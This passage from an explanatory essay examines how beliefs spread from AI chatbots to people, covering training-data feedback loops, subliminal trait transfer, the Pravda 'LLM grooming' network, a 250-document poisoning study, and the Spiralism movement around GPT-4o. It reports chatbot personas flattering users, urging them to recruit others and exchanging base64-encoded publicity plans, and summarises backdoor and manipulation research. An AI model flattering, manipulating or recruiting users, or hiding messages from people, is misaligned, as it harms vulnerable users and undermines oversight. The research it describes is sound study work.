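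When R is close to 1, a small reduction in R greatly lowers the total. Lowering R from 0.9 to 0.8 would halve the total to 50,000, as would halving the number of people the model convinces directly. R is also an average, and individuals can differ widely from it. It would be 0.9 if nine people out of ten convinced nobody and the tenth, who had a popular video channel, convinced nine. A response aimed at the few people with large audiences might then achieve more than one aimed at every user.

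R also depends on how long people hold a belief. Someone who convinces an average of one person every ten months and gives up the belief after five months has an R of 0.5. In the political experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, most of the AI's effect faded within months, which would leave most people little time to pass on what they had learned. A follower who talks to the chatbot every day might hold the belief for much longer.

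### Why R is hard to estimate

When everyone has access to the same model, two friends who share a belief may have taken it from each other or separately from the chatbot. In a simple version of the problem, each round of adoption takes a month:

new adopters this month = D + R × new adopters last month

D is the number of people the model convinces directly each month, and R is the average number of people each new adopter then convinces. If a survey finds 1,000 new adopters every month, D could be 1,000 and R zero, or D could be 100 and R 0.9. Switching off the model would end the spread at once in the first case and only slowly in the second. Mapping who knows whom doesn't tell the two cases apart, because friends often use the same apps and ask about the same things.

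Withdrawing a model can help estimate R, because D then falls to zero. If the number of new adopters drops from 1,000 to 600 the following month, R is about 0.6. In practice, users may move to another company's model that promotes the same idea. A decline in posts, such as the one among Spiralists after OpenAI retired GPT-4o, may also only mean that believers have stopped posting.

A randomised experiment would give clearer results. Researchers could give a chatbot to some employees in each of many offices. In half of the offices, chosen at random, the chatbot would always write "mug", and in the other half it would always write "cup". The researchers would then record how colleagues without access to the chatbot speak. They would also have to keep its emails and documents away from those colleagues, or they would be measuring direct exposure again. If the colleagues said "mug" more often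 in the "mug" offices, the word must have reached them through the chatbot's users.

### Beliefs that circulate between people and models

An idea can return to training data through AI-written text, or through text by someone who learned the idea from a chatbot and wrote about it in their own words. Filtering out AI-written text would remove only the first kind.

Even a small bias can grow if enough of a model's training text comes from earlier models. As an illustration, suppose that 10% of what people write independently supports some claim, and that each model repeats the claim 2 percentage points more often than its training text does. If *a* is the share of training text that reflects the previous model's output, support for the claim in the training text eventually settles at:

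10 + 2a / (1 − a) percent

When *a* is 0.1, support settles at about 10.2%, hardly more than without the loop. It reaches 12% when *a* is 0.5 and 28% when *a* is 0.9. The independent writing limits the bias. If people who used to write independently start repeating the model, *a* rises even though a person wrote every word.

Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) studied this kind of loop for beliefs in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*. They argue that models learn what people believe, repeat it to them with apparent authority, and then learn from the strengthened beliefs. A person may take the model's answer as independent confirmation, although it partly reflects what she and others wrote earlier. Over time, a population could become very confident in a false belief without new evidence. This lock-in is dangerous because people who are sure of something have little reason to look for evidence against it.

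The researchers simulated the process and also examined records of real conversations with OpenAI's models. They found sudden, lasting drops in the diversity of the conversations after OpenAI released new versions. This is consistent with lock-in but fairly weak evidence for the whole loop, since the mix of users or tasks might have changed at the same time. The records also can't show that a belief passed from a user into training data and back to other users.

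A loop can also remove ideas. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024), Shumailov and colleagues found that when each model learns from the previous model's output, rare content disappears first. Gerstgrasser and colleagues later found that models do not collapse this way if developers keep the original human text and add the new material to it. Keeping the old text would help preserve unusual views, but it would not stop a new false claim from entering with the added material.

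### Traits hidden in unrelated data

A model can also pass on a preference through text that doesn't mention it. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud, Le and colleagues instructed a model to love owls and had it write lists of numbers. They removed anything that wasn't a number and trained a copy of the original model on the lists. The copy named the owl as its favourite animal about 12% of the time before this training and more than 60% of the time afterwards. Copies trained on numbers from a model that hadn't been told to love owls showed no such change.

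Harmful tendencies passed on in the same way. When the numbers came from a model that had acquired such tendencies in earlier training, the new model gave harmful answers to about 10% of ordinary questions. The researchers had already removed numbers with sinister associations, such as 666, and reading the remaining training data would not have revealed the problem.

The effect occurs because two copies of the same model begin with identical internal settings, and training one to imitate the other's output, whatever the subject, tends to move its settings towards the other's. The effect mostly disappeared when the two models had different starting points. It is therefore a greater concern when a company uses one model to write training data for a closely related one than when different companies train models on the open web. People share no settings with the model, so there is no reason to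 think that reading the numbers would make them fonder of owls.

### Seeding the web on purpose

Someone can try to get chatbots to repeat a claim by publishing it on many websites. A model may learn the claim during training, or find it later when searching the web to answer a question. The second route is faster, and it is easier to detect because the chatbot often links to its sources. It is also easier to stop, since a company can block a website from its search results without retraining the model.

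The best-known suspected case is the Pravda network, a group of about 150 websites that republish pro-Russian material in dozens of languages. The American Sunlight Project, a non-profit that studies disinformation, estimated that the network was publishing at least 3.6 million articles a year. Because few people visit the sites, the project's researchers suggested that the network intended its articles for AI systems, a practice they called "LLM grooming".

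Two audits in 2025 reached very different conclusions about whether it worked. NewsGuard, which rates the reliability of news sites, asked ten chatbots about 15 false claims the network had spread, and reported that they repeated the claims 33% of the time. Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues, in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, tested four chatbots and found that only 5% of answers repeated disinformation and 8% referred to the network's sites. They concluded that the chatbots mostly used these sites when there was little reliable information on a subject, and that the network had probably not manipulated the models.

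The two figures measure different things. NewsGuard chose claims it already knew the network had spread and asked about each in three ways, one of which imitated a user trying to produce disinformation. That is a reasonable test of whether a chatbot can be made to repeat a claim, but it overstates how often an ordinary user would see it. The second audit covered fewer chatbots and questions, so it could have missed subjects on which the network does better. The gap in reliable information also doesn't rule out deliberate seeding, since someone who wanted to influence chatbots would have good reason to choose subjects that few other people write about.

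An auditor could separate the two routes by asking each question with web search on and again with it off. If the false claim appears only with search on, the chatbot is probably repeating pages it has just found. If it also appears with search off, the model may have learned it in training, though possibly from sources outside the network. Neither audit measured whether readers believed the claims or passed them on.

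Planting something in training data may take little text. In October 2025, researchers at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute reported that 250 documents were enough to make models of several sizes produce gibberish whenever a prompt contained a particular phrase. The number needed hardly changed as the models and their training data grew. A false claim about a well-known war may need more documents, because the training data would also contain thousands of accurate reports, while a rare trigger phrase appears in almost no other text. The result is more worrying for obscure subjects, where a few hundred pages could be most of the relevant training data.

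## Spiralism, a belief that spread through chatbots

Spiralism is a loose set of mystical beliefs about AI consciousness that spread through chatbots and their users, mostly in 2025. It is the best-documented case in which people seem to have taken a whole belief from language models, rather than just a word or a game strategy. The evidence is much weaker than for "delve" because nobody ran an experiment. Most of it comes from one independent researcher, Adele Lopez, who found the cases by reading posts.

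### What users and chatbots posted

A typical case began with a long, personal conversation. Știrile ProTV's *Inteligența Artificială și-a creat propria religie, Spiralismul*, a Romanian summary of an investigation by The Verge, describes users who confided in a chatbot and then asked what it believed. The chatbot gradually began to write about its own consciousness, rights for AI and "the Spiral", a vague symbol of unity and growth. It told users they were pioneers and urged them to spread the message. Lu and colleagues found that models drift furthest from their usual persona in conversations like these, about emotions or the nature of AI.

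In September 2025, Lopez described in *The Rise of Parasitic AI* what such users did next. In April, someone with an ordinary, sometimes long-inactive, Reddit account would report having "awakened" an AI. In May, the same person would introduce it on forums about AI consciousness with a long manifesto written by the chatbot, and would gradually stop posting about earlier interests. By June many of these users had begun a project, and by July some accounts posted almost nothing that a human had written. Lopez warns that the timing and order varied considerably.

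About 30% of the cases Lopez tracked reached the project stage, according to CivAI's March 2026 article *Parasitic AI*. Some users founded online communities or campaigned for AI rights. Others wrote "seeds", short prompts meant to bring out a similar persona in someone else's chatbot, or "spores", which describe a particular persona so that a user can recreate it in another model.

Some users also copied and pasted messages between two chatbots. In one exchange the chatbots switched to base64, a standard encoding that people cannot read at a glance. Lopez decoded it and found rules against violence and a publicity plan of three posts a day on X, one comment a day on Reddit and two articles a week on Medium. Each recruit's first task was to paste a prompt into several AI systems and report what happened. This is direct evidence of an attempt to spread the belief, but it does not show whether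 the attempt succeeded.

The posts shared a peculiar vocabulary. "The Flame" meant an AI's self-awareness, "the Ache" meant the pain of losing all memory between conversations, and many messages included triangular symbols from alchemy. These symbols are useful to investigators because hardly anyone else uses them, so an account that suddenly adopts them probably got them from a chatbot or another Spiralist.

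Some messages consisted almost entirely of symbols. Lopez gave one of these messages to five models and told them only that it was a message for an AI. Three produced similar, vague statements about freeing thought from its limits. Kimi K2 interpreted it as advice on protecting human imagination. Claude Sonnet 4 denied seeing any meaning in it, though Lopez thought its answer showed otherwise. Lopez concluded that the symbols conveyed something, but not very accurately.

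### Counting the cases

Lopez looked through hundreds, possibly thousands, of accounts, mostly on Reddit. She used no AI tools, in case a model distorted the results. When readers asked how common the phenomenon was, she said she had recorded 115 specific cases and had searched only about half of the forums on one list. She estimated the total at anywhere from about 2,000 to tens of thousands.

Most later reports give a single figure of about 10,000. TechRepublic's *What Is Spiralism?* (2026) correctly presents it as Lopez's uncertain estimate for one point in 2025. Loupia's *Le « spiralisme », cette croyance née autour des chatbots d'IA* (2026) says Lopez had recorded about 10,000 cases, nearly ninety times her actual count. Even 10,000 people would be about one in 80,000 of ChatGPT's weekly users in October 2025.

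Lopez could find only people who posted publicly about their chatbot. They are more likely than others to start a forum about it, so the 30% figure probably overstates how often these conversations lead to a project. The figure is also uncertain because of sampling error, which alone gives a range of roughly 22% to 38% if the figure is based on about 115 accounts.

Lopez wrote CivAI's article, so it is not an independent check on these figures. However, Știrile ProTV reports that CivAI's co-founder, Lucas Hansen, had noticed the phenomenon without knowing of her work.

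A second researcher could have produced a better estimate by searching separately and comparing lists. Biologists use this method to count animals:

total ≈ (cases on first list × cases on second list) / cases on both lists

Suppose the second researcher found 100 cases, five of which were among Lopez's 115. The estimate would be 115 × 100 / 5, or 2,300. If only one case appeared on both lists, it would be 11,500. The method assumes every case is equally easy to find, but the most active accounts would tend to appear on both lists, which would make the estimate too low. The estimate would also leave out people who never posted.

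### The GPT-4o updates

GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in May 2024, started the vast majority of the cases Lopez found. The popular explanation is that an update in April 2025 made the model too flattering. The dates do not fit this very well:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| November 2024 | Earliest case that Lopez later identified |
| January to March 2025 | A small number of cases |
| 27 March | OpenAI updates GPT-4o |
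| Early April | Cases increase sharply |
| 10 April | ChatGPT gains a memory of past conversations |
| 25 April | OpenAI releases the flattering update, then withdraws it after four days |
| June and July | Posts written wholly by AI reach their peak |
| 7 August | OpenAI removes GPT-4o from ChatGPT, then restores it within days |
| 13 February 2026 | OpenAI retires GPT-4o from ChatGPT |

SMARTmania's *AI chatboti si vymysleli vlastní víru. Misionáře si našli mezi lidmi*, a Czech summary of The Verge's investigation, places the boom shortly after the 25 April update. But Lopez's records show a sharp increase about three weeks earlier, so the April update could have added to the boom but not started it. She thinks the 27 March update is the more likely cause.

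Memory also arrived after the increase had begun, although Lopez thinks OpenAI may have tested it on some users beforehand. It could still have helped keep a persona going, since a user could close a conversation and find the same character the next day. SMARTmania mentions that the feature reached Europe later than other regions, so if memory mattered a great deal, cases among European users should have increased later too.

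Lopez also tested several versions of GPT-4o from 2024 and 2025, asking each the same question ten times. According to Știrile ProTV, mentions of spirals rose steadily from version to version until they were about ten times as frequent. The steady rise suggests that OpenAI's tuning had moved the model in this direction over months rather than in a single update. However, the test was small, and one answer that repeats "spiral" many times can inflate the count of mentions, so it would be safer to count the answers that contain the word. The test is now difficult to repeat because, according to one user who compared them, the versions that remained available to developers after the retirement all date from before the boom.

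### Themes already in the models

A model can write like a Spiralist without being trained on Spiralist posts. Lopez brought out similar behaviour in Gemma 3 4B, a small Google DeepMind model whose training text ends in August 2024, before the earliest known case. Conversations between copies of Claude Opus 4 in the "spiritual bliss" state were also similar. In one message, reproduced by CivAI, a copy gives thanks "in one spiral" between rows of spiral emojis.

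Some users found their chatbot's supposedly unique insights on other people's pages and accused those people of theft. This suggests that the chatbots had produced the ideas independently.

The Gemma test shows that posts from the 2025 boom were not a necessary source, but it doesn't rule out older material. Religion Watch's *Self-generated spirituality by AI?* (2025) covers an earlier AI-generated religion that had devotees and its own cryptocurrency by January 2025. Commenters on Lopez's essay pointed to still older examples, such as "Sydney", a persona of Microsoft's Bing chatbot, and published conversations between AI models. Gemma may have learned from some of these, and from the far larger body of human writing about spirituality.

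Lopez was also trying to produce the behaviour in Gemma, so her test shows what the model can do rather than what it tends to do. She believes that users can fairly easily bring out such a persona in almost any model, but that GPT-4o was nearly alone in adopting one when the user had not tried to bring it out. Some input from the user still seems to have been necessary, since the persona did not appear when GPT-4o talked to itself.

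### Copied prompts and users' expectations

If users had copied prompts from one another, that would explain most of the similarity between chatbots. Lopez found only a few full transcripts, and in those the user had often started with a seed prompt. She tried a few seeds on GPT-5, and about half the time they produced the right kind of persona. One commenter argued that people had designed these prompts to bring out a wise spiritual character, and noted that the seed in one of Lopez's examples came from a teacher of "sacred geometry" who also talks about spirals.

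By 2026, however, Lopez had concluded that most cases began without a seed. Her few transcripts may have been misleading, because people who publish whole conversations are probably more interested in prompts than most. Copying also cannot easily explain the earliest cases, because there were few seeds to copy then. But even a user who never pasted a seed may have read a post about an awakened AI and known what to ask, so cases without a seed may not all be independent of one another.

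Lopez had the impression that people were more likely to be affected if they used psychedelics or a lot of cannabis, had a mental illness, a neurodevelopmental condition or a past brain injury, or were interested in mysticism. She had no comparison group, so these traits may just be common on the forums she searched. Some personas opposed Spiralism, but they seemed to be repeating the user's own view. Users' expectations can explain why a chatbot answered a spiritual question in a spiritual way, but not why so many answers used spirals.

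Asking the chatbot doesn't resolve the question. CivAI quotes a user who had believed for six months that an AI might be conscious, until Claude Sonnet 4.5 challenged what the user's ChatGPT persona had claimed. When the user confronted ChatGPT, it replied that it had been trying to please. Lopez points out that this reply may also have been an attempt to please, since the user now seemed to want a confession.

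### Which conversations become public

The personas' requests to spread their message may look more common than they were, because researchers mostly see conversations that users publish. Suppose that 1,000 people each have a mystical conversation with a chatbot, and that in 50 of these the chatbot asks the user to post about it. If half of those 50 users do so, and 1% of the other 950 post anyway, about 35 conversations become public. The request appears in 25 of them, or more than 70%, compared with 5% of the original 1,000.

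This filter works even if nothing evolves. Selection in the stronger sense would also require the published text to produce new personas, which then produce more text. Seeds can do this, and people can alter a seed each time they share it, keeping the versions that work best. Nobody has shown that later seeds work better than earlier ones. An investigator could test this by collecting dated seeds from public forums and trying them all on the same unchanged model.

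The evidence best fits a combination of these explanations. Many models could produce these themes, GPT-4o did so unusually easily by spring 2025, and some users encouraged it. Only some conversations became public, and those looked more alike and more missionary than the conversations as a whole. Copied prompts probably increased the number of cases later.

### When OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o

If GPT-4o was the main source of Spiralist posts, they should have become rarer when users lost access to it, which happened twice. The first time, in August 2025, OpenAI replaced the model with GPT-5 but restored it within days after users protested. An OpenAI employee who posts as "roon" said that many of the protest messages he received were "clearly written by 4o".

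OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT for good on 13 February 2026. By then only 0.1% of users chose it each day, which Fortune (2026) estimates at about 100,000 people. *OpenAI Just Killed the ChatGPT Model* (Small, 2026) reports that more than 21,000 people signed a petition to keep it. Most signers were probably not Spiralists, since many people were attached to the model as a friend or partner.

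Lopez noticed less Spiralist activity after the first withdrawal, but she told a commenter that the number of cases still seemed to be growing, though more slowly. The Verge reported that posts fell sharply after the second withdrawal, but about half of the accounts Lopez had originally recorded remained active and devoted to the subject.

CivAI's article appeared less than three weeks after the final retirement. In it, Lopez wrote that about half of the accounts she tracked had stopped posting about the Spiral since August 2025. If about half were still active the following summer, few of her original accounts can have stopped between the article and that summer. Either many stopped within days of the February retirement, or the retirement had little effect on how many stopped. If it had little effect, the fall in posts came mostly from accounts that stayed active but posted less often,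 or from newer accounts outside her original group.

A chatbot had written most of these believers' posts, so some may have stopped posting without changing their minds. Other users moved their personas elsewhere. One observer who had followed such accounts reported that most of them switched to Claude and that their posts were usually less extreme afterward.

The withdrawals therefore support the view that GPT-4o drove much of the public activity, but they do not show how much, because there was no comparison group and journalists were writing about Spiralism in the same period. A stronger study would compare Spiralist forums with similar forums whose members had always used other companies' models. The withdrawals also do not show the belief's reproduction number, since believers could still turn to other chatbots.

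Devotion to Spiralism can outlast the model that started it. Some believers, though, gave it up while GPT-4o was still available, often after catching the chatbot in an obvious lie. One apologised on Reddit for every earlier post and asked others to be patient with people going through the same thing.

TechRepublic reports that newer models can still produce Spiralist themes under some conditions. This doesn't prove that they learned the themes from believers' posts, because Gemma could already produce similar text without exposure to any such posts. To detect a feedback loop, researchers would have to show that a model trained on Spiralist posts produces these themes more often than an otherwise identical model trained without the posts.

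### The word "parasitic"

Lopez calls a persona parasitic when it harms its user and gets the user to spread more such personas. She points out that parasites in nature do not need to intend anything. In her view, most of the Spiralist personas she found, though not all, met the definition because they reinforced false beliefs. According to CivAI's article, they also encouraged addiction to chatbots and pushed users towards a manic state.

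One critic objected that her essay paid too little attention to what the users believed. An account of Christianity as strange text that infects people and makes them build churches would miss the main point, that Christians think their religion is true. Similarly, someone who believes an AI is suffering has an understandable reason to post on its behalf. The critic called such posting misguided altruism.

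Lopez replied that good motives don't change what the persona does. She compared the users to ants infected with a fungus that controls their behaviour, and said the ants might feel happy while spreading it. She also thought many users acted partly from an inflated sense of their own importance, which the chatbot had encouraged. Another reader defended her approach, arguing that claims about AI consciousness could spread in the same way whether or not they were true.

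The critic answered that such an account still has to explain why people pass on this idea and ignore hundreds of others they get from ChatGPT. That explanation must involve what they believe and feel, and without it nobody can predict which idea will spread next. The critic's position is stronger for preventing a second case, but Lopez's approach is better for finding cases because it relies on behaviour that outsiders can see.

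Lopez's claim about harm has less support than her claim about spread. Public posts show that users published seeds, but they show little about users' sleep, work or families. Lopez left out details of individual users' beliefs to protect those users from hostile attention, which also makes her judgement hard to check. She told the critic that she had tried to write that most cases were harmless but couldn't honestly do so.

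*Persona Parasitology*, a later essay, draws predictions from the comparison with parasites, which it describes as imperfect. Biologists often expect a parasite to be milder if it depends on its host's survival. If the comparison holds, personas that depend on a long relationship with one user should do less harm than those that spread quickly through copied prompts.

### Whether it is a religion

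Jacobs (2026) reports in *Spiralism* that the psychiatrist Joe Pierre sees Spiralism as an example of the ELIZA effect rather than a real religion or sect. The ELIZA effect is people's tendency to attribute understanding to a program that produces human-sounding text. It is named after a 1960s chatbot that imitated a therapist, mostly by turning users' statements into questions.

There is good evidence for his view. Lopez was unsure how much shared doctrine existed beyond the recurring themes, and SMARTmania reports that many accounts got almost no response. However, The Week's *Spiralism is the new cult AI users are falling into* cites reporting by Rolling Stone that believers found each other on Reddit and Discord and worked together to spread their ideas. Zak Stein of the AI Psychological Research Coalition calls language models machines for making cults, even if a cult has only one human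 member. His description fits both the isolated users and those who worked together.

Many people seem to have adopted Spiralist ideas from a chatbot, and some of them tried hard to pass those ideas on. There is much less evidence that they convinced people who had never had a similar conversation with a chatbot. Most members of a Spiralist forum may have joined after their own chatbots introduced them to the Spiral.

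### AI-associated delusions

A delusion is a false belief held firmly despite strong evidence against it. Psychiatrists do not normally count beliefs common in the person's culture or religion. Believing that an AI is conscious is therefore not in itself a sign of illness. Lopez stresses that psychosis was the exception among the people she found, and she considers it a separate but related problem, which ChatGPT's memory may have made worse.

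One reader described an episode that lasted from April to late June 2025, with high energy, little appetite and too little sleep. Another reader recognised these as signs of mania. Lopez agreed that "mania" described the typical case better than "psychosis", but said she would like a psychiatrist's opinion.

TechRepublic describes a June 2026 clinical review in *NPP—Digital Psychiatry and Neuroscience* that covered a broader set of reported delusions. The researchers proposed an "amplification spiral" (the name is unrelated to Spiralism), in which a chatbot picks up the user's language, gives increasingly personal answers and confirms unsupported beliefs that another person might question. They present this as a hypothesis that still needs clinical testing.

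Researchers can easily test part of this without patients by giving several models the same delusional statements and comparing the replies. Phonandroid's *ChatGPT a créé une nouvelle religion qui a déjà des adeptes* mentions a comparison in which Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 Instant reinforced delusional ideas less than GPT-4o, Grok 4.1 Fast and Gemini 3 Pro. This shows that a company's choices affect how its chatbot responds, but it doesn't show how often the responses make anyone ill.

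Case reports can't show that either. Suppose one person in 10,000 developed delusions each year for reasons unconnected with AI. Among 800 million users, that would be 80,000 people, many of whom would probably talk to a chatbot about what they were experiencing. The illness can also lead to the chatbot use, because someone in early mania may sleep less and spend the night talking to a chatbot. To tell these possibilities apart, researchers would need dated records of both chatbot use and symptoms, and a comparison with similar people who did not become ill.

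## Deciding which influence is harmful

Proof that an idea spread from an AI system doesn't show that anyone should stop it. Language models have talked people out of conspiracy theories in some experiments and into them in others, and both results are good evidence of AI-to-human transmission. A company or regulator that has detected an influence therefore needs separate grounds for calling it harmful. Five questions cover most of what matters:

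- Is the idea true or, if it is a practice, does it work?
- Did it spread because of the reasons for it, or by exploiting a weakness in people's judgement?
- Would the people it changed endorse the change if they learned its cause?
- Does the same push reach everyone?
- Can people undo the change?

Truth matters most when people act on a belief. A false belief about the dose of a medicine can kill someone, even if she formed it honestly. But a word such as "meticulous" is neither true nor false, and many political questions have no agreed answer to check against. On such questions a decision-maker has to rely on the other four tests, because if she treats her own opinion as the answer, she will find harmful influence wherever people come to disagree with her.

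### Persuasion and manipulation

It is often hard to tell whether an idea spread through reasons, partly because philosophers disagree about what manipulation is. *The Ethics of Manipulation* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2018) discusses several definitions. One is influence that bypasses a person's reasoning. This covers subliminal advertising as people imagine it, but not guilt trips, which don't bypass reasoning completely. Another is hidden influence, which covers a writing assistant with secret instructions but not nagging, which is obvious to the person being nagged.

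According to *Interpersonal Manipulation*, the most influential account treats manipulation as trickery: the manipulator tries to make someone break what the manipulator considers the rules of sound belief, desire or emotion. The paper rejects this account, claiming that it fails where it matters most. *Influencer-Centered Accounts of Manipulation* (Werner, 2024) examines a version by the philosopher Robert Noggle in which manipulation has to be intentional. If Noggle is right, a chatbot without intentions can't manipulate anyone, even if it flatters a user into a delusion.

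For decisions about AI systems, it is more useful to count any influence that bypasses or exploits a person's judgement as manipulation, and to consider intent only when assigning blame. A practical test is whether what persuaded the person is relevant to whether the idea is true or worth adopting. Praise for a user's rare insight, for example, is irrelevant to whether her chatbot is conscious. Guilt is sometimes relevant, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that making someone feel guilty about a seriously immoral plan may not be manipulation.

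Accurate information is a harder case, because it can mislead through selection or framing. Some evidence suggests that patients are more likely to choose an operation when told that 90% of people survive it than when told that 10% die. A model that offers people dozens of true facts, all supporting one side, may be giving them reasons and also exploiting a weakness in their judgment.

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) separates two kinds of harm. Manipulation causes process harm whenever a system tries to get around someone's reasoning, even if the attempt fails. It causes outcome harm when the person believes or does something against their own interests as a result.

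The researchers measured both process harm and outcomes in nine experiments on public policy, finance and health, with 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. They gave Gemini 3 Pro a covert goal, such as promoting one side of a policy. For some participants, they also told the model to use particular manipulative tactics. A control group read one-sided information cards instead. The model used the tactics when told to, and it changed people's beliefs and behaviour. However, using the tactics more often did not consistently make it more successful. An auditor who counts these tactics in transcripts is therefore measuring process harm, and needs an experiment with people to measure outcomes.

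### Endorsement, reach and reversal

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes rational persuasion as honest argument that leaves people with beliefs they "authentically endorse", but notes that researchers disagree about where rational persuasion ends. One way to test endorsement is to tell people how they were influenced. For example, an experimenter could tell users of an opinionated writing assistant that it had hidden instructions, then ask for their opinions again a week later.

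People's answers about whether they endorse an influence can mislead. Someone may reject a sound belief only because it came from a chatbot. An influence that changes people's values may also change what they endorse. In *Why You Don’t Believe in Xhosa Prophecies*, the AI safety researcher Jan Kulveit warns that losing control to AI "will probably feel fine", because people would have adopted a culture that explains why it is good. For slow changes in values, it would help to ask people beforehand which kinds of influence they would accept.

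An influence that reaches everyone can do more damage than the same influence on a few people, because people's mistakes are no longer independent. *AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (2026) reviews research on this problem, known as algorithmic monoculture. If two doctors each misdiagnose one patient in 20, independently of each other, both will be wrong about only one patient in 400. But if both simply follow the same model, and the model is wrong about one patient in 20, they will both be wrong about the same one in 20, and a second opinion will catch none of the errors.

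A decision-maker can wait longer for better evidence if people can undo the change. The shift in values that Rahman and colleagues measured disappeared within minutes, and a company can retrain a model that overuses a word. But some losses are permanent. In USC Dornsife's *AI is changing more than your writing*, the social psychology researcher Yalda Daryani says of languages and traditions that "once they disappear, we can't get them back."

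### Four cases

The tests don't add up to a score, since one very bad answer can outweigh four good ones. They do separate four of the best-studied cases fairly clearly:

| Test | "Delve" | False belief corrected by a chatbot | Strategy found by machines | Spiralist mission |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True or effective? | Does not apply | True, if the correction is accurate | Effective | Main claim unproven |
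| Reasons or weakness? | Neither, mostly habit | Mostly evidence | Visible results | Often flattery |
| Endorsed? | Some people may have avoided it | Probably, but untested | Probably, but untested | Some apologised, others stayed |
| Same push for everyone? | Nearly, for a time | Depends on the models' instructions | Only in groups that began with machines | No, a small minority of users |
| Reversible? | Yes, its use has fallen | Yes, with new evidence | Yes, six of 15 groups lost it | Partly |

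"Delve" gives a regulator nothing to act on, since nobody is worse off for saying it.

A chatbot that tries to correct a false belief does good only if its conclusion is true and its method is honest. If it uses invented evidence to argue someone out of a conspiracy theory, that person ends up with a true belief, but the chatbot has still done process harm. The person may also return to the theory after learning that the evidence was made up.

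The machines' strategy is the clearest benefit, because learners could compare scores and then try the strategy themselves. Its only weakness is that everyone might end up using it. If the rewards then changed so that early losses no longer led to higher scores later, there would be nobody to copy a better strategy from.

Objections to the Spiralist mission are better based on the chatbots' flattery and their requests to recruit others than on whether the mission's claims are true, because nobody can yet prove whether a model is conscious. A company can stop its model from flattering users or asking them to recruit others without taking a position on AI consciousness or restricting what believers say.

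### The argument from lost diversity

A population can also lose something even though no single idea it adopts is harmful. Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani (2025), in *The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought*, review the concern that people who rely on the same models will come to write and think alike. In steps, the argument is:

1. Groups solve problems and adapt better when their members think differently.
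2. Models' output varies less than the human work it replaces.
3. People who use models take on some of this sameness.
4. Most people use a few similar models, so they become more like one another.
5. Later models learn from the result, and nothing restores the lost variety.
6. A culture that relies on models will therefore become worse at solving problems and adapting.

The second step has good support. *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* (2026) compared ideas from people with ideas from GPT-3 or GPT-4 in five datasets. The models' ideas were less diverse in all five, by margins ranging from small to very large. *Individual Gain, Collective Loss* (2026) reports another team's finding that essays by people added two to eight times as much variety to a collection as essays by GPT-4.

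It is less certain how alike different companies' models are. In 2025, Jiang and colleagues asked 25 models for a metaphor involving time, 50 times each. They reported that the answers formed two clusters, one describing time as a river and the other as a weaver, and called the general pattern an "Artificial Hivemind". Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, ran a similar test on 15 newer models. About 80% of the answers mentioned a river but only 14% a weaver, and there were many rarer comparisons. The answers still varied little, but time was among the least varied of the 12 topics they tried.

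Schaeffer and colleagues' more important objection is to how similarity was measured. Jiang and colleagues counted two answers as alike if their similarity score was above 0.8, and pointed out that answers to unrelated prompts scored far lower. But answers to the same prompt share a subject and a format even when their ideas differ, and Schaeffer and colleagues found that 20–32% of such pairs also scored above 0.8. The pairs in the original study did so two to three times as often, so some of the similarity is real. The original study also did not compare the models' answers with human ones. Schaeffer and colleagues could make the models' answers more varied just by changing the prompt.

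*Generative AI and Creativity* (2025) pooled six comparisons of people working with and without AI, from four studies with 1,017 participants. People's ideas were less diverse when they had AI help. The effect size was −0.86, which researchers would usually call large, but it is based on only six comparisons and its plausible range is −1.33 to −0.40.

Nguyen, Tschiatschek and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamics of Collective Diversity in Human-AI Co-Creation for Creative Tasks*, studied how diversity changes as more people adopt a model. They collected short stories and scientific hypotheses that people had written alone, that the model Qwen3 had written alone, or that both had worked on. If a share *x* of the population uses the model, then:

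diversity = (1 − x)²·H + x²·A + 2x(1 − x)·B

H is the average difference between the work of two people who don't use the model, A is the average for two people who do, and B is the average for one of each. If H is 0.6, A is 0.4 and B is 0.7, then diversity, the average difference across all pairs of people, is 0.60 when nobody uses the model, 0.62 when a fifth of people do, 0.60 when half do and 0.40 when everyone does. A model that makes its users' work more alike can therefore increase diversity while few people use it.

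In Nguyen and colleagues' data, diversity generally fell as AI use increased, while average quality rose. Diversity fell fastest when people copied the model's answer. Developing ideas back and forth with the AI helped preserve diversity, as did using a mix of models and personas.

A large experiment found the opposite effect when people read AI ideas rather than writing with AI. In *How AI Ideas Affect the Creativity, Diversity, and Evolution of Human Ideas*, Ashkinaze, Mendelsohn and colleagues (2025) asked 844 volunteers for creative uses for everyday objects, such as a tyre, and received 3,414 ideas. Participants first saw examples. The control group saw six ideas from people, while the examples in other conditions included a few or many ideas from ChatGPT, with or without a label. Each new idea became an example for the next participants, in chains of 20.

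Conditions with many AI ideas produced a more varied pool. The effect was 0.31 with labels and 0.26 without, on a scale where 0 means no difference and 1 means every value in one group is higher than every value in the other. The ideas were no more creative when scored by a program trained to predict human ratings. Without AI, people's ideas became more alike along the chain, and the researchers think the AI's suggestions interrupted this.

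These findings are compatible with the studies that found a loss of variety. In Ashkinaze and colleagues' experiment, participants read AI ideas and then had to produce their own, whereas in most of the other studies the AI helped with the work. The experiment used one simple task, GPT-3.5 and short chains. It can't show whether ChatGPT would keep adding variety once everyone had seen the ideas it produces most often.

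The fifth step has the least evidence. *Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate* (2026) cites evolutionary modelling in which a way of using AI that benefits each writer becomes common even as the group loses variety. Nguyen and colleagues also cite a study in which people's work remained more alike after they lost access to AI. Neither the modelling nor the study tracks a whole culture for years.

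The first step also needs qualifying, because a group gains little from varied beliefs about the dose of a medicine. Daryani and her colleagues raise a concern that doesn't depend on problem-solving. They argue that models favour Western, high-income, educated, liberal and male perspectives. If so, people with other traditions would have to change most.

### Kulveit's argument about ideas that harm their carriers

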